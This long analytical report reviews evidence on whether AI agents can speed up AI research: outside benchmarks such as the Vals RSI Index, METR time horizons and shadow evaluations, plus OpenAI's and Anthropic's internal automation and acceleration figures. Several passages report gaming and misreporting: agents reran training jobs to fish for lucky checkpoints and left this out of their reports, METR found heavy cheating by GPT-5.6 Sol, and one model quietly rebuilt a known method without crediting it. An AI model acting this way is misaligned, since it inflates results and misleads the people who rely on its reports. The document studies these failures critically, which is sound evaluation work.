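The agents then gave the equation puzzles less weight. The development score on those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not, which suggests that equations were not limiting the model's leaderboard score. In response, the meta agent changed the policy for the fourth round, telling the agents to look for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score.

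Shi and colleagues see this as discovery, because the loop "changed what counted as evidence". I think they are partly right, since the mismatch in round three is too large to be noise and the agents located its source with a sensible experiment. But people had already written the rule that the leaderboard outranks the development score, and had told the meta agent to watch the gap between them, so the agents only had to work out where the rule applied. It is also unclear whether the new policy was any better, because the evidence is a single extra point on a noisy leaderboard.

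The leaderboard still gave the agents useful feedback. Without it, they could not have detected that their own metric had failed, and they might have kept optimizing for it.

### What the paper discloses about compute and people

Shi and colleagues mention clusters of H200 chips and a campaign of several weeks, but they do not report chip-hours, tokens or cost, or name the language model behind the agents. The length of a training run is also unclear, because a comparison with smaller projects calls it "multi-week" but also says that feedback arrives after hours or days. If each of the 32 runs had used eight chips, the total would be about 6,100 chip-hours at one day per run and 86,000 at two weeks.

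The paper reports that nobody intervened between the building of the workspace and the final submission. There is no log to support this claim, but it is specific and may well be true. Much of the human work came earlier. People built a workspace that already scored 0.80, wrote the meta agent's rules, and redesigned the whole system after the failure of an earlier version that had separate agents for data, training and evaluation. The paper does not say how many runs that version used or how long the redesign took.

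Some of the six points may also have come from other human entrants' ideas, if the agents could read the contest's discussion forum. The agents could reach the leaderboard, but the paper does not report whether they could read the forum. NVIDIA counted over 1,000 discussion posts during the contest and says that one entrant's published work became a foundation for later solutions.

### Two readings of the same result

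Shi and colleagues say that any system worth calling recursively self-improving must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model, and that theirs has met this requirement once, "narrowly defined". They do not claim that recursive self-improvement is solved or nearly solved, and they list as limits their use of one campaign, one base model and one benchmark. They also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. They had no human entries for comparison, so they treat those runs only as evidence that the loop works mechanically at that size.

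Chen and colleagues use the study mainly as an example of a development score that diverged from its target. They put it among the 24 studies that mention recursive self-improvement as motivation, so it is not among the 90. They record a partly separate test but no audited reruns, matched-budget comparison or null control. They also say that Shi and colleagues do not interpret the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement. That description is a little too simple, given the standard that Shi and colleagues claim to have met.

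The census codes overrate the study in one respect. They count the leaderboard as a partly separate test, so its score in each round counts as an audit across rounds, which raises the study to the second-highest of five grades of evidence. Nobody checked that grade by hand, and it does not show that the study's one outside test was also used to steer the loop.

Every round began from the same workspace, which could have been the campaign's most informative feature, though neither reading makes much of it. The campaign was nearly a comparison of search policies from the same starting point, and later policies led to better models. But each policy also carried forward the best settings found so far, so later rounds began with part of the answer. To find out whether the meta agent had learned to search better, the team would have to remove those settings from the fourth round's policy and compare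 it with the first round's policy on a new set of puzzles.

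## What do outside tests of AI research agents show?

In most published studies of self-improving systems, the team that built the system also evaluated it. Outside organisations now run their own tests, in which they give AI research agents a problem and score the results. Most of these tests measure how well an agent improves another system in a single run, so they don't show whether a self-improving system can get better at making improvements.

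An early outside test is METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), for which 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research-engineering problems. They made some progress in 82% of the attempts but matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

### Four tasks with a measurable score

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) covers more of the work of building a language model. Its October version compares 27 models, each running as an agent in an off-the-shelf scaffold until its time runs out. Results on the first two tasks are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text, so lower is better.

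| Task | Budget | Final scoring | Start | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours, one H100 chip | Size after a clean rerun | 2.92 | 1.2435 | 1.2505 |
| Improve a program that trains a small language model | 24 hours, one H100 | Retraining, then hidden text | 1.3699 | 0.85 | 0.8232 |
| Improve an AI judge of web apps | 12 hours, no chips | 24 hidden apps | 50% | 93.6% | 81.5% |
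| Train a model to answer financial questions | 30 hours, 16 smaller chips | 126 hidden questions | 35.4% | 59.4% | 44.5% |

The compression task has no hidden data, so the agents can study the whole file. This is fair because the claim concerns only that file. The size of the decompression program also counts towards the result, so an agent would gain nothing by hiding part of the text in the program.

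The language-model task resembles the training-program example. The agent edits the program and measures each version on development text. When time runs out, Vals AI retrains the submitted program from scratch three times, for 30 minutes each, using seeds the agent has not seen. The result is the median of the three runs on hidden text.

All 27 agents improved on the starting program, and three beat the published reference score of 0.85, where lower is better. They were Claude Fable 5.2 (0.8232), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.8308) and Gemini 4 Carbon (0.8427). The reference is a 2019 model that took 175 hours to train on an older Google chip, while the agents had a faster chip and could draw on seven more years of published methods. Vals AI says that the best submissions mainly combined and tuned known techniques, and that its test does not reproduce the conditions of the 2019 paper. The result is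 good evidence that an agent can turn existing ideas into a strong training program in a day, but not that agents find new ideas.

Agents did much worse on the financial task. Only seven of the 27 beat the model they started from, while two matched it and 18 scored lower. Three of the seven gains were smaller than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance on 126 questions. Opus 5.5's nine-point gain is probably real, although the highest of 27 results is likely to include some luck.

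The agents' methods help explain the spread in scores. Claude Opus 5 found that the starting model left out a required argument in about 84% of its early calls to a search tool. The agent then generated training examples to correct this error, and the score rose to 42.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500, then chose a checkpoint by testing whether the model completed simulated tool calls. That test was a poor measure of whether the answers were right, and the score fell to 3.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions, rejected both, and submitted the original weights with better prompts. This submission scored 40.0%, the fourth-best result.

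*PostTrainBench* also found that agents fall short in post-training, though they made substantial progress. Its agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve a base model on a particular benchmark. The best agent reached 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned models. Progress may have been more common there because a base model leaves more room for easy gains than one that can already do the task.

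### How the choice of scale changes the picture

Vals AI converts each result to a logarithmic scale on which 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is the reference and 1 is a theoretical best. The index is the average score over the four tasks. Fable 5.2 has the highest index, at about 0.38, followed by Opus 5.5 at 0.37.

The average is hard to interpret because the references differ so much. A score of 0.5 means matching a specialised compression program in the first task, a 2019 research paper in the second, the highest agreement between two human annotators in the third, and the commercial model Muse Spark 1.2 in the fourth. Vals AI acknowledges that these are not a uniform measure of the best human performance. If it had chosen a stronger training program as the second reference, the same agents would have scored lower.

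The scale also exaggerates some small gains and hides losses. In the financial task, GPT-6 Astra improved the model by 0.08 percentage points and received a score of 0.08. A gain 300 times as large would have matched the reference but earned only about six times the score. GPT 5.5 spent $2,411 and reduced the model's accuracy to 1.5%, for a score of zero. Kimi K3 also received zero, although it noticed that its trained models were worse and returned the original unchanged, a result a laboratory would much prefer.

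*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a larger test from the data company Scale AI, which uses a different scale. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development. Yi and Gosai measure how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score an agent closes on a hidden test. For example, an agent that raises accuracy from 11% to 74% closes 71% of the gap to 100%. Of the 13 models they tested, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks.

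This looks very different from the Vals AI result for training a small language model, perhaps partly because the two use different scales. The best possible score in RSI Bench can be zero loss, which no language model can reach on ordinary text because text is never fully predictable. Fable 5.2's result of 0.8232 earns 0.54 on Vals AI's scale and closes 71% of the gap to Vals AI's theoretical best of 0.6 bits per byte, but only 40% of the gap to zero. Since 40% is still far above RSI Bench's 6.2%, the pre-training tasks in RSI Bench probably also started from stronger baselines or were harder to improve.

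### Are newer agents better improvers?

Every agent in the Vals RSI Index starts each task from the same point with the same time and chips, so the results also allow a rough comparison of successive models. These are the results for Anthropic's Opus series.

| Agent | Compression (bits per byte) | Model training (bits per byte) | AI judge | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.928 | 1.107 | 78.4% | 0.0% |
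| Opus 4.7 | 1.661 | 0.923 | 61.8% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.488 | 0.912 | 76.3% | 35.4% |
| Opus 5 | 1.393 | 0.898 | 74.3% | 42.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.312 | 0.831 | 74.0% | 44.5% |

Each model did better than the one before on three of the four tasks, but the oldest model did best on the fourth, the AI judge. The pattern on the other three tasks is too regular to be luck, so later models in this series are probably better at making improvements on tasks of this kind. These results don't show that AI made the later models better, because Anthropic's staff, data and computing power also changed between versions.

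Differences between individual agents are less reliable. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Opus 4.5 ran without extended reasoning. The agents had equal time and chips, but the cost of a run varied, ranging from $24 to $852 in the model-training task. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have identical results and costs on two tasks, so the table may include the same run twice.

Qwen 3.8 Max measured some of the noise itself. To check whether the scores for its AI judge were reliable, the agent kept resubmitting an unchanged version of the judge alongside new ones. This null control led it to reject several changes that had looked like improvements. In the final evaluation, three tests of its one submission gave 73.2%, 74.6% and 70.7%. The top four agents on this task are only about two points apart, so their order means little.

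METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though METR calls this figure very uncertain.

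Six models started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped the program up by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models again did better, but even the best agents were worth using only for small improvements to a program that people had already made more than 20 times faster.

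### What agents gain from a day of feedback

A single final score can't show whether an agent learned anything during its run. In AutoResearchExam, where agents see only validation scores, Bespoke Labs therefore ranks agents by the time-weighted average of their hidden-test reward:

(r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T,

where rᵢ is the hidden reward of the best submission by validation score during interval *i*, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval, and T is the whole run. An agent that reaches 0.5 at once and stays there scores 0.5. An agent that has 0.2 for the first 12 hours and 0.7 for the next 12 scores only 0.45, despite its better final result.

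The agents kept improving on the hidden tests throughout the 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours. Fable 5.1 did better on average after that, and by hour 22 it had a narrow lead on the time-weighted measure. Astra would therefore have won a one-hour test, and Fable a one-day test. Submitting more often did not help, as the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the result.

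Some agents mostly adjusted the settings of a method they already had. Bespoke Labs used a language model to classify 200 rounds from each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted settings in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7.0% for Fable 5.1. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because some agents adjust settings privately between submissions.

Another experiment suggests that much of what an agent learns in a long run can be stated in one sentence. Bespoke Labs summarized insights from earlier runs in a one-sentence hint and gave it to new agents, which worked for 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Opus 5's average reward from 0.441 to 0.547. A full run reached 0.592, so the hint provided about 70% of the full run's gain.

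*RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests one part of AI research, the choice of training data. Agents revise their data strategy for a fixed model, with the same training software and resource budgets. In 58.33% of settings, a later attempt beat the agent's first valid one. That figure is difficult to judge without a control for chance. If an agent made five equally good attempts, random variation would make one of the later four score highest 80% of the time, even if the feedback was useless.

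### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder assignment that Epoch AI gave to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

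Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by adapting methods it had already learned. But its technique slowed training considerably, and the figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both agents reported more than this. They reran almost identical training jobs until chance produced a better score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Choosing the best result ordinarily benefits from luck unintentionally, but these agents exploited that luck on purpose. Anyone using such an agent would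 have to check its logs as well as its results.

Newer models also fell short, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original even when given the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle. The results also show that such a test quickly becomes outdated, because it can measure discovery only in models trained before the paper appeared.

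SDPO is also a demanding standard because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work. Comparing an agent with a published success is therefore like comparing it with the best of many human attempts. A human team with 3,000 chip-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have found nothing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so Fable 5's result may understate what the company's strongest model could do. The two agents did not reproduce one good human result, but how they compare with a typical researcher is still unknown.

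### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

When an agent cheats, evaluators have to decide how to count the attempt. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. The same attempts gave three very different estimates, depending on how the cheating was counted.

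| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is right for measuring how often the agent does the job as intended, but it underrates a model that cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards the agent for defeating the test. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. The 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

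METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and did not enable fully automated AI R&D. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. If that is impossible, publishing all three figures, as METR did, is much more informative than choosing one.

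### Whole research questions

The tests described so far give agents a metric, but much research starts without one. Kirgis and colleagues developed "shadow evaluations" to study this kind of work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked an author of each paper, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission.

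One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for chips, and open web access.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow. However, they were impressed that the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. They also thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas.

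After those first ideas, both agents stopped exploring too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. It never returned to the question, though it had more than four days left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

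Both agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They used less than half of their budget for model calls, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

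Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the assignments, since rerunning a job until a number rises helps an agent only when its goal is to raise that number.

People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours after seeing complete drafts, and asked for clearer writing. The last two interventions could only have helped the agents, so they don't weaken the negative result.

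To check whether the model or scaffold had caused the failures, the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a dataset with real changes to test its detector on, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution, so the failures were not limited to one model or scaffold.

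Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of 30% for an agent's paper earning at least a weak accept. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would be rejected 49% of the time. The specific faults in the papers and their very low scores are stronger evidence than the number of rejections.

The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Their criticisms were probably not just prejudice, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same points. But those reviewers rejected every draft from the agents' own review process, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one. A fairer test would also give human researchers who are new to the question the same six days, since some of them might also fail, and would hide from the graders who wrote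 each paper.

### Why the tests give different pictures

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that agents can speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making systems more efficient, but that this won't lead to broad recursive self-improvement. Both belong to the shadow-evaluation team and acknowledge that they are known for doubting that explosive progress is near. They reason that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If agents made only half of AI research a hundred times faster, the whole would go about twice as fast. Tests such as the Vals RSI Index also leave out the choice of problem and metric, which people make in advance.

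Much of AI development, however, may consist of problems with a measurable answer, such as making training faster or a finished model cheaper to run. If solving enough of these produces a better research agent, the cycle of agents improving agents could speed up even though no agent can write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Numerical tests are also easier to repeat and compare, and their results don't depend on a grader's taste.

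Agents also fail at some narrow tasks, however. The financial task in the Vals RSI Index is narrow and has a numerical score, yet 20 of 27 agents failed to improve the model. The quality of the feedback agents get during a run may explain their results better than whether the task is narrow or open-ended. In the language-model task, agents had 100 MB of development text on which they could measure almost exactly what the final test would measure. In the financial task, they had 27 sample questions. In the shadow evaluations, they had reviews that listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and they could not tell which mattered most.

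Vals AI could test this explanation by repeating the financial task with 27 sample questions for some agents and 2,000 for others, and scoring both groups on the same hidden questions. If most agents given 2,000 beat the starting model, better feedback would remove much of the obstacle, and laboratories could often pay for it. If most still failed, the agents would need better judgement about what to try. Feedback might also help explain why, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeed much more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

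## What do the AI laboratories' own figures show?

Outside tests measure how well agents handle problems that an evaluator chose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argues for direct evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such evidence in 2026. This evidence describes real research, but nearly all of it comes from teams that already use AI every day, so it rarely allows a comparison with the same work done without AI.

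### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published a first account of its research agents in September 2026 and an expanded one on 18 November. The first examined tasks that OpenAI's research staff had given to coding agents since January. An AI classifier labelled each task's outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, excluded those with uncertain outcomes, and omitted data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

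In November, OpenAI gave rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages come without task counts, but chance is not the main worry. Even if each figure for the shorter tasks were based on only 50 tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% would be about two and a half standard errors.

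Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, which is running a finished model for users. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

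Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes can make such rates inaccurate. Suppose 1,000 tasks include 300 clear successes, 300 clear failures and 400 uncertain outcomes. The calculated success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is probably between 30% and 50%, because a researcher who uses an agent's code leaves a record of success, while one who gives up on the agent may leave no record.

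Some apparent successes may also be failures. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI's own classifier did the grading in September. If newer agents describe their work more convincingly, false successes could increase along with real ones. Independent experts could check this by grading a few hundred tasks from March and October without knowing which month each came from.

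### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The table illustrates how large this effect could be with a hypothetical case in which agents do only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing inference code. The later success rates are OpenAI's published figures for those tasks, and the other numbers are invented.

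| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 10% | 59% | 39% | 79% |
| Inference code | 90% | 19% | 61% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

The overall rate doubles, as it did at OpenAI. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same as in March, October's agents would have succeeded about 30% of the time (0.10 × 79% + 0.90 × 25%). Better agents therefore account for 7 points of the 23-point increase, and the rest comes from researchers delegating more monitoring.

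Something like this shift did happen. When OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work agents do best, were among the categories that grew most notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by estimated length corrects for only part of this, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another. The net effect of delegation could therefore be to raise or lower the success rate.

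OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the October rate recalculated for March's mix of tasks. A better test would be to give October's agents a random sample of March's tasks, with all the files saved as they were at the time. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be under five percentage points, so a real doubling would be obvious. OpenAI would have to make sure that the newer model's training data did not include the finished work.

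### Spending, speed and ideas

OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more than they did in the summer. The table shows daily use per researcher, valued at list prices for outside customers, which may be well above OpenAI's own costs.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

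In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, according to Infobae, the figure was 5.7 such days per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per working day in a five-day week. It had risen elevenfold since May. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time yields 3.1 times as much science. Agents fail, repeat one another's work and wait for experiments to finish. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI's available compute had grown too.

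The models' rate of improvement has changed much less. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year across the industry's leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two indexes use different benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence of any acceleration.

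The closest thing to a comparison without AI is a survey in which OpenAI asked research staff how much they would give up to avoid losing frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or, when asked separately, 30% of its compute.

These answers imply a speed-up under the model used earlier to separate the effects of staff and compute, in which progress is proportional to staffᵃ × computeᵇ × the contribution of AI. If a team would progress as fast with agents and 60% of its staff as with all its staff and no agents, the agents multiply its speed by 1/0.6ᵃ. That is 1.29 if a = 0.5, and 1.67 if a = 1. If the team would progress as fast with agents and 70% of its compute as with all its compute and no agents, the multiplier is 1/0.7ᵇ, which is 1.09 if b = 0.25 and 1.43 if b = 1.

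The trade was hypothetical, and some staff may have imagined falling back on older agents, in which case the full effect of AI would be larger. Still, a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.7 is much smaller than one might expect from the growth in agent use. In another internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This shows that the newest model is valuable, but the poll did not measure how much it speeds up research.

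OpenAI's token spending does not show what share of its compute went to experiments that agents proposed or ran. The September account gives some figures on chips, though for a different purpose. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in this group of jobs, but they do not show how many of the jobs agents had proposed.

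OpenAI interviewed researchers to find out where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every idea they named as central, while models helped carry them out. Their answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report. Infobae reports that some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

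If these accounts are right, OpenAI's process still needs new human ideas for each model. But the interviews may understate the agents' contributions, because the interviewees were judging their own work and might not count many small improvements by an agent as a central idea. OpenAI could test the second researcher's account by training small models with and without the change Codex suggested.

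### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI carries out, with less emphasis on whether individual tasks succeed. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses the Epoch AI scale described earlier. At AL4 on that scale, Claude "leads" a task while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index:

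1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Raj adds that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that, at a minimum, Claude did large parts of it under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

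The rise from under 1% to 26% looks enormous partly because the index counts tasks above a threshold level of automation. If automation levels follow a bell curve, the August figures imply an average of about 3.7 with a standard deviation of about half a level. With the same spread, a share of 1% in February would imply an average of about 2.8. An increase of about 0.9 levels in the average would therefore be enough to raise the share from 1% to 26%. That is still a large change for six months, but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

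People also need to check the ratings. A separate Claude model may make the same mistakes as the first, such as overlooking corrections that staff made in conversation and never wrote down. The index would also rise if a new version of Claude rated its own involvement more generously than people would. Anthropic could choose a random sample of the tasks and ask the staff who did them for independent ratings.

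The index does not measure speed or human hours. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the overall speed, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. At current levels of automation, the effect on progress therefore depends heavily on how much Claude speeds up work that people still lead.

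Anthropic reported that during a week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part. If the AI-driven compute is included in the AI R&D total, it cannot have been more than about half of that total, since otherwise safety work would have taken more than 6% overall. This is only an upper limit, but Sarma and colleagues found no laboratory that systematically reports the AI-driven share.

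Some observers extrapolate from the index. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the work could be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. The two published endpoints, 1% in February and 26% in August, fit very different paths. A straight line through them reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it around February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to automate. Even at 90%, people would still supervise the work.

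### Are Anthropic's models improving twice as fast?

A high level of automation matters for recursive self-improvement only if it makes the models improve faster. Anthropic treats a twofold speed-up as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

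Estimates have risen since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

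METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free tokens. Their main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models.

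The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

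The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is harder to establish, because no group of Anthropic researchers worked without AI for comparison. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it at present. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Taken literally, the 80% means that if Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI itself has multiplied its speed by about 1.7, not 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1 if it is three times as fast.

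| Total speed-up | Speed-up without AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. But METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

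Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that disclosing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR's independence gives its conclusion more weight than Anthropic's own estimates, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR and Anthropic researchers are both unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

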